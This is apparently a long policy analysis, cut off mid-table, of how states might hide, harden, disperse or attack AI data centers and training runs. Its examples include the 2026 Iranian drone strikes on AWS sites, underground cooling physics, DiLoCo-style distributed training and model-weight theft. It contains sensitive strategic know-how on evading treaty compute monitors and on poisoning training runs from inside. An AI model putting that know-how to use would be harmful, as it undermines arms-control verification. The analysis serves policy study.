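How large a project can be hidden matters for agreements that limit the size of training runs. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the lowest limit in three days but would need eight years to reach the highest. A lower limit covers more of the dangerous models but requires monitors to find much smaller sites, and the limit has to keep falling as algorithms improve.

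More efficient chips have a similar effect. Epoch AI projects that Google's Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028 while using 395 megawatts. That is about 2,300 per megawatt, compared with 840 in its current estimate. At the 2028 ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and need roughly as much power and cooling equipment as a site that holds 10,000 today.

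Better algorithms don't necessarily help a hidden project catch up, because an open project benefits from them too. Suppose an open project has a million H100-equivalents, a hidden one has 10,000, and both use the same algorithms. If neither adds chips and the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the hidden project will reach any given level about four years after the open one.

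How much that delay matters depends on what the state wants. A government that wants the most capable AI in the world would fall too far behind by running a small hidden site. One that wants a particular capability, such as a model that can find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, may be able to wait until the computing it needs fits in a building that nobody notices. This is closer to a bomb program, where a small plant can eventually produce enough uranium even if a rival has a much larger one.

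The hidden project's delay also depends on whether it has access to new algorithms. Unlike chips, published methods can reach it without a shipment that a rival could detect. The AI Futures Project's scenario therefore restricts research on algorithms and allows progress mainly through more computing at monitored sites. *Plan A* also suggests encouraging algorithms that work well only at large scale, which would help legal projects but not small hidden ones. Nobody yet knows how much research could be steered this way.

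Even with such restrictions, the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI may keep falling. Astral Codex Ten argues that if hardware like that in a university laboratory became enough, governments could no longer verify an agreement, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines. A commenter on *Plan A* suggests how far the requirement could fall with a very uncertain estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100.

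## Whether data centers can be hardened

A large AI data center is too big to hide for long, so its owner has to consider whether it could survive an attack. That question was mostly theoretical until March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf region.

### What the drones hit

Before sunrise on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS site damaged it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, calls the strikes the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

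These were ordinary commercial sites that ran banking, payment and other services, and they had the usual security. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) lists guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Iran said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, but RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these sites hosted any military computing.

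Much of the damage came after the explosions. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and additional damage from the water used to fight fires. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* reports that a fire at one site led to the main power and backup generators being shut off. JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes* describes an internal Amazon document that recorded 3 to 4 centimeters of water on the floor and only 19 server racks offline. But staff had to evacuate, which prevented repairs until they could return.

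AWS first expected repairs to take hours, then at least a day. By March 3 it was warning that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data and resources held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and has promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

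AWS had planned for the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The zones are all within 100 kilometers of each other, but far enough apart that one fire or flood should not reach two. An enemy with drones, however, can choose to hit several. In Bahrain, the damage reached more than one zone and exceeded what the design could withstand.

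A second Bahrain zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline, and Iran attacked an Amazon site there again on July 21. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN story, counts at least five data centers that Iran and the United States had attacked by August, including one in Iran. The long outage therefore reflects repeated attacks and a continuing war as well as the original damage, and AWS has not published enough to separate their effects.

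### What the Emirates plan to change

G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the region's largest AI project, the UAE-US AI Campus, with American partners. The 2025 plan was for 5 gigawatts of capacity on a single 26-square-kilometer site in Abu Dhabi. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the first phase, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

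The UAE's AI data center project will probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground, according to six unnamed people who spoke to Reuters for *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Other likely changes include missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. No Emirati official has announced a new design, and Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said work was going ahead as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously.

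The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, is going ahead above ground with some added protection. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. The state-backed Saudi company Humain says its plans for more than 6 gigawatts are on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

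Foreign customers and insurers look less certain. OpenAI was to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Insurance costs have risen sharply. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Gulf governments will build anyway because they have cheap energy, can commit money for decades, and are close to users in South Asia and East Africa. Construction so far supports this, but the finished buildings may still lack tenants.

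### Underground data centers that already exist

Companies have been putting servers underground for years, usually in old mines, bunkers or caves. The Chinese internet company Tencent instead dug tunnels into hills in Guizhou, a province with a cool climate. The site began trial operations in 2018 and has room for about 300,000 servers. If each drew 400 watts, they would use 120 megawatts, so a large underground data center is possible.

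Oracle, one of the American partners in the Abu Dhabi project, opened an underground data center in Jerusalem in 2021 that was designed with rockets and missiles in mind. It has nine floors, reaches about 50 meters below a technology park, and cost $319 million. The upper floors have much less than 50 meters of cover, but an attacker without large penetrating bombs would struggle to reach the lower ones.

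Neither site has had to withstand a serious attack, and both are far smaller than a 5-gigawatt campus. Size matters because of heat.

### Getting the heat out

Because a data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, the heat has to leave as fast as the electricity arrives. Rock is a poor conductor, so a mountain absorbs very little of it. If water carries the heat away, the flow required is:

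flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × temperature rise)

Warming a cubic meter of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 megajoules. A 100-megawatt site gives off 100 megajoules of heat every second. If the water passing through the site warms by 10 °C, the site needs 100 ÷ (4.2 × 10), or about 2.4 cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every 17 minutes. A 1-gigawatt site needs ten times as much, and a 5-gigawatt site would need about 120 cubic meters a second, nearly twice the average flow of the Thames at London.

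Engineers have other options, but each has to end in the open:

| Way of removing the heat | 100 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Water warmed by 10 °C | 2.4 m³ per second | 24 m³ per second |
| Air warmed by 10 °C | 8,300 m³ per second | 83,000 m³ per second |
| Water evaporated in cooling towers | 3,600 m³ per day | 36,000 m³ per day |

Letting the water or air warm by 20 °C would halve the flow, but air would still be impractical for a deep site of this size. At a brisk 10 meters per second, the 100-megawatt flow in the table would need eight tunnels to bring air in and eight more to let it out. Each tunnel would be 10 meters wide and 10 meters high, and would leave an opening in the site's protection.

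Evaporative cooling uses far less water than river cooling, but its towers have to stand in the open air. A closed loop of pipes reuses the same water but still has to release its heat somewhere outside. Some Norwegian data centers in old mines and military storage sites use cold fjord water, which is efficient but depends on intakes at the shore. Cooling is more difficult in the Emirates' mountains because the country is a hot desert.

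An underground reservoir could absorb the heat for a while. If it held 100,000 cubic meters of cold water that could warm by 40 °C, it would cool a 100-megawatt site for about two days and a 1-gigawatt site for less than five hours. That could keep a site running through a short raid, but not through months of war like those in Bahrain.

### What stays outside the mountain

Bringing in electricity poses the same problem. A 100-megawatt site needs high-voltage lines and a substation, where transformers reduce the voltage to a level the building can use. Large transformers stand outdoors, weigh hundreds of tons and need their own cooling.

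Generators inside the mountain would remove the need for power lines but add to the heat. An engine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity must burn 250 megawatts of fuel to supply 100 megawatts, and all 250 leave the mountain as heat. It would use about 600 cubic meters of diesel a day, enough to fill 20 tanker trucks.

The power stations are even more exposed. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). No government could put that much generating capacity underground. Soliman acknowledges that strikes on Gulf power plants would threaten the region's AI plans more seriously than the attacks on data centers have.

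A buried AI site is therefore a natural target for functional defeat. But a data center recovers from a loss of power or cooling better than an enrichment plant. A power cut can wreck spinning centrifuges, whereas overheating chips normally shut themselves off before they are ruined, and a training run can restart from the last saved copy of the model. Unless the attacker strikes again, it gains only the time needed to repair the outside equipment.

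Burial also protects the computing equipment, the most expensive part of the site. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites an average of $11.7 million to build one megawatt of data center capacity in the United States. Soliman puts the cost of a complete AI site at $30 million to $50 million per megawatt. If the two figures are comparable, the building, power and cooling make up about a quarter to two-fifths of the total, and most of the rest is chips and other computing equipment. An owner who lost the coolers but kept the chips would therefore keep most of the investment.

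### Air defense, spare parts and faster repair

Philip Wray, an insurance executive quoted in the CNN story, described data centers as giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment and said little could be done to harden them against bombs and drones. That is fair for most existing buildings, but new ones can be better protected, at least against drones, which carry much less explosive than bombers. Thick concrete and space between buildings can contain the damage from one hit, and the flooding and fire at Amazon's sites suggest that better separation inside a building would help too.

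Air defense can stop many drones and missiles before they arrive. By Soliman's count, 253 of the 5,208 drones and 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles that Iran had launched in the war by May 6, 2026, had hit something. He concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present". But about 5 percent of the drones got through, and one or two hits can put a data center out of action. The table shows the chance that at least one drone reaches its target, if each has the same independent chance of doing so. The last column assumes that the site's own defenses stop four out of five of the drones that national defenses miss.

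| Drones aimed at one site | National defenses only (5% get through) | With site defenses (1% get through) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Site defenses help a great deal against a small raid, but a determined enemy can send more drones. The table also assumes that the defender never runs out of interceptors, but RUSI lists depleting them among Iran's aims. Soliman notes that defending a whole country is usually harder than defending a few points. Visible defenses can give away a hidden weapons plant, but an AI campus whose location is already known loses no secrecy by having them.

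Faster repair may help a data center as much as stronger walls. Suppose an attacker knocks out a site's outdoor equipment six months after each repair. If repairs take one month, the site runs for six months out of every seven, or 86 percent of the time. If they take two years, it runs only 20 percent of the time.

The longer figure is realistic for some parts. In 2025 buyers of large power transformers typically waited two to three years for delivery, and manufacturers of large gas turbines had orders booked several years ahead. An owner can avoid most of that wait by buying spare transformers, pumps and coolers before a war and storing them away from the site. Idle spares cost money, but far less than a second set of chips. Transformers are often built to order, so the spares also have to suit the site.

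Chips are harder to stockpile because they are the scarcest item and lose value as quickly in storage as in use. But a strong roof protects them better than it protects any other part, so hardening the building complements stockpiling spares for the rest of the equipment.

### Is a tunnel worth the wait?

The cost of digging is not the main obstacle to putting a data center underground. A 100-megawatt site needs about 20,000 square meters of floor, at the density of the 10,000-chip site in the previous section. If the halls were 6 meters high, their volume would be 120,000 cubic meters. Even at an assumed price of $1,000 per cubic meter, excavating them would cost $120 million, or about 3 percent of the cost of a complete $4 billion site. Shafts, access tunnels and longer cooling pipes would add to the cost but probably not change its scale.

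Delay is a bigger drawback of building underground than expense. A data center is much simpler than the plutonium plants that the Soviet Union and China dug into mountains, so a country that is good at tunneling could finish an underground one sooner, but not in the roughly four months that xAI needed in Memphis. A project that waits four years for an underground site gives up four years of computing that a rival above ground can use.

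Chips also lose value quickly, because newer ones do more work for the same money and power. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value each year, it has lost about two-thirds after three years. An owner who runs chips above ground for four years before moving them into a tunnel would protect only about a quarter of their original value.

A tunnel stays useful longer than the chips inside it. Operators can install newer chips every few years, so a government that expects to face the same enemy for decades may find the investment sensible. But it has to guess what future chips will need. Each new generation has drawn more power per rack, so pipes and shafts that suited the old equipment may be too small for the new, and enlarging them inside a mountain is slow.

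| Protection | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air defense | Small or moderate raids | Large raids; limited interceptors |
| Thick roofs and space between buildings | Drones and small missiles | Large penetrating bombs |
| Spare equipment and repair crews | Damage to power and cooling | Repeated strikes; loss of chips |
| Deep tunnels | Nearly all conventional bombs | Years of delay; power and cooling stay outside |

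The cheaper measures are usually better than burial for a large AI project in a hurry. Most of them take effect sooner, and they protect the equipment that a tunnel leaves outside. Burial makes more sense for a small part of the project, as in the Emirati idea of putting only the most sensitive data in mountains. Storing data uses far less power than training a large model, so it gives off far less heat.

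How well hardening works also depends on the attacker. A concrete roof that stops an Iranian drone would do little against bombs from an American B-2. Against a rival with heavy bombers, only putting the chips deep in rock protects them from a direct hit, and the owner still has to restore power and cooling after every raid.

### Sabotage from inside

Concrete and interceptors don't protect against an attacker who gets in through a network or with a staff pass. Data centers were targets of cyberattack long before anyone bombed one. Computers control the pumps, chillers and power supplies of a modern site, so malicious software could in principle stop the cooling. The Stuxnet malware got into Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the centrifuges were underground.

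An AI project is also vulnerable because its product is software. An intruder who slightly changed the training data or code might make the model unreliable without leaving any sign of an attack. The developer could lose months of work before noticing the problem, or could blame it on an ordinary mistake. An intruder could also copy the model weights, which would give a rival much of the project's benefit while leaving the original running.

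People with legitimate access can do the same things more easily. A large site depends on researchers, technicians, cleaners, equipment suppliers and repair crews, some of whom need access to its most sensitive systems. Burial helps a little because a site with two or three entrances is easier to guard. But the chips still need maintenance, and researchers usually work from offices elsewhere.

In the MAIM proposal, states try hacking and insider sabotage before bombing. If that is right, a government that spends heavily on tunnels and little on network security is preparing for the less likely attack. The usual precautions against hacking and sabotage are to limit each person's access, require two people for important changes, and keep critical systems off outside networks. Limiting access slows research, as it did in the Manhattan Project, because researchers have more trouble finding faults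 in work they can't see.

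## Spreading an AI project over many sites

A government that cannot hide a large AI data center, and does not have time to dig a tunnel for it, can divide the work among many smaller sites. How well this works depends mainly on how much data the sites have to exchange.

| Part of the project | What the sites exchange | How well it disperses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights, code and training data | One copy, then occasional updates | Very easily |
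| Inference | Questions and answers | Easily, if each site has enough chips to run the model |
| Small experiments | Instructions and results | Easily |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts at problems one way, new weights the other | Fairly well |
| The largest training runs | Updates as large as the model itself, over and over | With difficulty |

Storing an extra copy of an AI model costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, takes up only 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A backup at another site can preserve the model if the original is destroyed, as backups preserved the data of some Amazon customers in the Gulf.

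Inference is easy to spread over many sites because clusters with their own copies of a model can process different queries without communicating. Researchers can also run ten small experiments at ten sites and bring back only the results. But testing whether a method still works at full scale requires a large cluster.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and developers adjust its weights to favor the attempts that succeed. Making the attempts takes most of the computing, and scattered machines can make them with slightly outdated weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how the startup Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. The machines that made the attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the weights.

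### Why the largest runs need fast links

At each training step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how every parameter should change. In data parallelism, the usual way to divide this work between sites, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then average their changes, so every copy is identical before the next step begins. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips in an ordinary run update one another several times a second.

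Sending an update at every training step is practical inside one building but very slow between cities. An update for a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the computing for each step takes 5 seconds, the chips are idle 97 percent of the time.

Sites can reduce the wait by exchanging updates less often or by rounding each number to fewer bits. The table shows the share of time the chips spend waiting for that link:

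| How often sites exchange updates | Two bytes per parameter | Half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 97% | 89% |
| Every 30 steps | 52% | 21% |
| Every 100 steps | 24% | 7% |
| Every 500 steps | 6% | 2% |

These figures include only one transfer. If the sites send their updates to a hub and then wait for the combined result, the transfer time doubles and the 6 percent rises to about 11 percent.

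### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is the best-known method for exchanging updates less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the total change in its weights. A second calculation averages these changes and uses the result to adjust the shared model, and every site resumes training from the adjusted version. The researchers who introduced DiLoCo in 2023 found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

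A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and exchanges them one at a time while training continues. The chips therefore spend little time idle, and data crosses the link in a steady flow instead of a huge burst.

The model copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes their average a less useful update. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single site to produce an equally good model.

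Newer results are more encouraging. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) compared training on eight separate groups of chips with ordinary training. The two methods produced about the same benchmark scores for models of up to 9 billion parameters. But scores can vary by a point or so by chance, which could hide a modest loss of efficiency. The largest AI models are also many times bigger than those tested.

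### Company sites on private fiber

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies have far more computing power and can lay their own cables.

Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model across several data center buildings near one another, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At that speed, sending one full update at two bytes per parameter takes 40 to 100 seconds. The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. Companies publish little about how they train their largest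 models, so bigger runs of this kind may exist.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines how far companies could take this with enough money. Its example is a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would exchange updates at every step, without DiLoCo. A step would take about 5 seconds, so each exchange would have to finish within a quarter of a second to keep the slowdown below 5 percent.

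Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds. Bandwidth is the harder problem. The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters, so each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits a second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day training run by at most five days.

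Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses and to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place. Scattered sites need more permits, more local workers and more complicated software. Meta, for example, has credited its recent Muse models to Prometheus, which *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes as a gigawatt-scale supercluster.

A 23-site network like Epoch AI's would solve a power problem but provide little protection from attack. Each site would be easy to find because it would draw 300 to 800 megawatts, and crews would have to dig cable trenches along major highways. A computing run could not move to the next step until every site had finished the current one, so losing one site would halt the run until operators reorganized it.

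### Volunteer networks on the open internet

Volunteer networks have much slower connections. Epoch AI calculates that, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, training a model with 671 billion parameters using ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years. These networks therefore rely on DiLoCo and heavy compression.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind as of March 2026. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave. The participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, each rounded to two bits. Changes too small to send accumulated until they were large enough. This method compressed each update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. With the same compression, the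 trillion-parameter update would take about two seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link, although nobody has shown that the method works on a model that large.

The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent, but it beat the finished model on some other tests. The two models learned from different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of dispersal.

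Even so, the run took only about 5 × 10^23 operations, which a single site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could perform in two weeks. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, used up to 112 H100 chips and exchanged updates for 7 minutes after every 38 minutes of training, or about a sixth of its time.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing behind the leading models. Computing in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, because it would take an enormous amount of donated or rented computing. A network as fast as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could complete a run similar in scale to GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 operations,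 in 100 days.

### A hidden network run by a state

A state facing attack could use the methods behind networks that anyone can join to link its own sites over ordinary leased lines. Suppose it has 20 sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each, small enough that their cooling equipment resembles a supermarket's. If the efficiency loss that Epoch AI calculates for eight sites grows steadily as sites are added, the 20 sites would do the work of about 11,000 H100-equivalents in one place. They could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in eight or nine months. A single site with the same hardware would need about five months but would be much easier to find.

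Scher and Thiergart therefore warn that monitors may have to watch even data centers with about 5,000 chips. One remedy they suggest is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that a link can carry the text of questions and answers but not training updates. This gets harder as compression improves, because the limit has to keep falling.

Dispersal cannot reliably hide a large AI project. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that a crash program by the US government could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, drawing 7.4 gigawatts. Spreading the program out would avoid having to bring all that power to one place, but at 10 megawatts per site, the government would need 740 sites. If 20 people at each site knew its purpose, nearly 15,000 people would share the secret. By Grimes's lowest estimate, there would be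 a 16 percent chance that one of them exposed it within three years. A rival could also notice the purchase of that many chips.

Traffic between sites could also help a rival find them. In the trillion-parameter example, a site that exchanged updates every 500 steps would send about 6 gigabits a second on average. Encryption would hide the contents but not which sites were in contact, so a rival that found one site and gained access to the network operator's records could use them to look for the others.

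### What happens when a site is lost

In the original DiLoCo, every site waits for the others at each exchange, so one failure can stall them all. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed that weakness by letting each group of chips train at its own pace. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived, even if they come from only one group. A group that drops out can rejoin by copying the current state from another group.

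In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed at least once a minute. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the system did 88 percent of the useful work it would have done without failures. Ordinary training did 58 percent, even with software that lets it continue without the failed chips.

Those failures were random and usually short, whereas an attack can permanently remove several whole sites. The run could still continue, but losing half the chips would roughly double the remaining time. The central program is also an obvious target. If an attacker destroyed the machines running it, the sites could not combine their work until operators restarted it elsewhere. Each site would still have a complete model.

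A training run spread over several sites is far more vulnerable to corrupted data than to a broken cable. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites connected by 1,000 kilometers of fiber and found that missing 2 percent of the exchanges between them made no measurable difference. In a test with a small language model, missing 20 percent raised the error by about 2 percent. But each block of 32 numbers in an update shares a scale that sets their overall size, and one wrong bit in every million of these scales was enough to ruin the run.

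Standard checks can catch accidental errors of this sort, but an intruder who controls a site can send harmful updates that pass them. Volunteer networks already have to guard against this. In Covenant-72B, a validator tested whether contributions improved the model, and the software limited each participant's influence. *Agora* (2026), which describes another open network, notes that an attacker may bypass the central gatekeeper and contact other participants directly, so each machine has to check the others' credentials. A state's own network would have fewer strangers but would need similar checks in case a rival took over a site.

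### Every copy can also be stolen

A backup at another site helps the weights survive bombing but gives spies another place to steal them from. For illustration, the next table gives each copy a 20 percent chance of being destroyed and a 3 percent chance of being stolen in a year of conflict, independently of the other copies.

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a rival steals at least one |
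|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 8 | Almost zero | 22% |

A second copy of the model's weights is worthwhile unless theft would be far worse than losing the model. From the fourth copy on, each one raises the risk of theft much more than it lowers the risk of loss. A developer can make theft of a backup less likely to expose the model by encrypting it, keeping it offline and storing the key elsewhere. But a site that runs or trains the model has to decrypt the weights, so spreading inference over many sites exposes the model more than storing backups does.

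Distributed training with DiLoCo has the same problem, because every site holds a full copy of the model. The developer can instead split the model so that each site holds only some of its layers. The startup Pluralis Research has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way. A thief would then have to break into several sites to steal the whole model. But the sites depend on one another at every training step, so losing one stops the run unless another site has a copy of its layers, and each copy gives a thief another place to steal them.

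Fast links between sites make a model easier to steal. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit a trillion-parameter model in less than three minutes, and the theft may not stand out because large transfers are normal in a distributed run. A site that handles only text can use a much slower connection. At 1 megabit per second, copying the same model would take about six months. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside one data center under strong security, which would make the model easier to monitor and harder to steal. However, the owner would lose the model if that data center were destroyed.

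Extra sites need extra staff, as they did in Germany's aircraft industry, and those people are a further risk. Researchers may also need access to several sites to find out why a run is failing, and an account with access to all of them undoes much of the benefit of separating them.

### What an attack would leave behind

Destroying half of a uranium stock halves the number of bombs that can be made from it, even if it is spread across many tunnels. But each copy of a model's weights is complete, so one surviving copy preserves the whole model. An attack could therefore wreck a project's ability to progress further without destroying the capability it already had.

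The owner of an AI model may never find out that a rival has copied it, because the original stays in place, whereas the owner of stolen uranium will probably notice that it is missing.

A state whose model weights survive an attack still needs chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model needs 25 of them just to hold its weights, or about 32 with room for the data it is working on. Those 32 chips would draw roughly 32 kilowatts. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would fit the model on a single eight-chip server, with some loss of quality. Almost any state that still has a small computer room could therefore run one copy.

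The number of surviving chips limits how many copies of the AI system the state can run. Suppose a project has a million H100-equivalents and an attack leaves it with 10,000. It could run about 31,000 copies before the attack and about 300 after it, each of which can handle many requests at once. Those 300 may be enough to find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, but they would not replace a workforce of AI systems doing research or running much of an economy.

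The state might find more chips in commercial data centers. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that even the largest data center held less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing power, so destroying a few big sites would leave most chips untouched. But many of those chips would be in other countries, and renting them means putting the model's weights on machines that someone else controls. A country that cannot import chips has only those it already owns.

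A state that kept its AI model but lost the chips to run it would in one way resemble Iran after the 2025 strikes, which kept its uranium but lost its known enrichment plants. But few other industries use enrichment centrifuges, while ordinary businesses use the same kinds of chips as an AI project. A state with an advanced commercial AI industry is therefore likely to recover some use of its model much sooner than Iran could rebuild a plant.

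A model that survives an attack also loses value faster than uranium does, because rivals with working data centers can overtake it within a year or two.

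## How each choice changes the attacker's decision

A rival watches how a state protects a program as well as what the program produces. A plant deep in a mountain is harder to destroy, but the rival may also conclude from its depth that the plant is for weapons, or that an attack has to come soon.

### What a rival infers from burial and secrecy

When President Obama revealed Iran's Fordow plant in September 2009, he said its size and configuration were inconsistent with a peaceful program. The plant had room for too few centrifuges to fuel a power station, but enough to enrich uranium for about one bomb a year. Building it under rock added to the suspicion, since commercial fuel plants rarely need that protection.

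The more a rival threatens to bomb, the less it can learn from seeing a site buried, because peaceful programs then have reason to bury their plants too. Suppose a rival initially puts the chance that a program is for weapons at 30 percent, and expects 80 percent of weapons programs to bury their plants. If only 5 percent of peaceful programs do so, seeing a tunnel should raise the rival's estimate to 87 percent. If the threat of bombing leads 40 percent of peaceful programs to do so, the estimate should rise only to 46 percent.

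Once a state's secret program is exposed, other governments may doubt its denials for years. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden enrichment program in 1991, and in 2002 many governments disbelieved Iraq's denials, although it no longer had an active nuclear program. Iran faces the same distrust over Pickaxe Mountain because it hid both Natanz and Fordow. South Africa persuaded outsiders that it had given up its bombs when it opened its records and former weapons sites to inspectors, but by then it had nothing left to protect.

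### The zone of immunity

Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister until 2013, argued that the deadline for attacking Iran would come well before Iran had a bomb, when its nuclear program entered a "zone of immunity". By then, enough of the work would be deep underground or spread over spare sites that Israel could no longer stop it.

A simple calculation shows why this could make an attack more likely. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival intends to build a weapon. The weapon would do the attacker 100 units of harm, and launching an attack would do it 20. An attack today has an 80 percent chance of success. If the attacker waits, it will learn what the rival intends and can avoid attacking if there is no threat.

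| Chance that a later attack would succeed | Expected loss from attacking now | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 40% | 30 | 40 |

If a later attack would work as well as one today, the attacker should wait, because half the time it will find that no attack is necessary. If burial will cut the chance of success to 40 percent, the attacker should strike now, even though it is no more certain of the rival's intentions.

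The calculation also helps explain why Israel and the United States disagreed about timing. American officials thought they had longer to decide because they had larger bombs. Israel did not attack in 2012, partly because many of its security chiefs opposed an attack and Washington urged it to wait. When Israel attacked in 2025, the United States joined in and bombed Fordow. The site was beyond the reach of Israel's weapons but still needed protection from American ones.

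The danger of attack lasts as long as the rival can see that the program will become safe but can still destroy it. Adding spare sites one at a time may prolong that danger, because each new site brings the program closer to safety without yet making it safe.

### Attacking without proof

Barak's argument assumes that the attacker already knows about the program. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study what happens when the attacker may not know. Earlier theories of preventive war focused on shifts in power caused by economic growth, which a country can't easily give up. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts come from a decision to arm, which a rival can try to deter.

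They argue that if the rival sees every attempt to arm, and would rather fight than face the finished weapon, a state that arms will be attacked and gain nothing, so it doesn't arm and there is no war. If the state might arm unseen, it has a reason to try to finish a weapon before its rival notices. The rival knows this, so a lack of evidence no longer reassures it. It may attack without proof, and some of those attacks will hit states that were not arming.

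A simplified version of this game shows how much visibility matters. Suppose the state gains 10 from having a weapon, loses 3 by developing it, and loses 10 if attacked, whether or not it was arming. For the rival, facing the weapon is four times as bad as launching an attack, and attacks always work. The table shows how often the state arms and the rival attacks when neither could do better by changing its behavior.

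| Chance that the rival detects arming | Chance that the state arms | Chance that the rival attacks without evidence |
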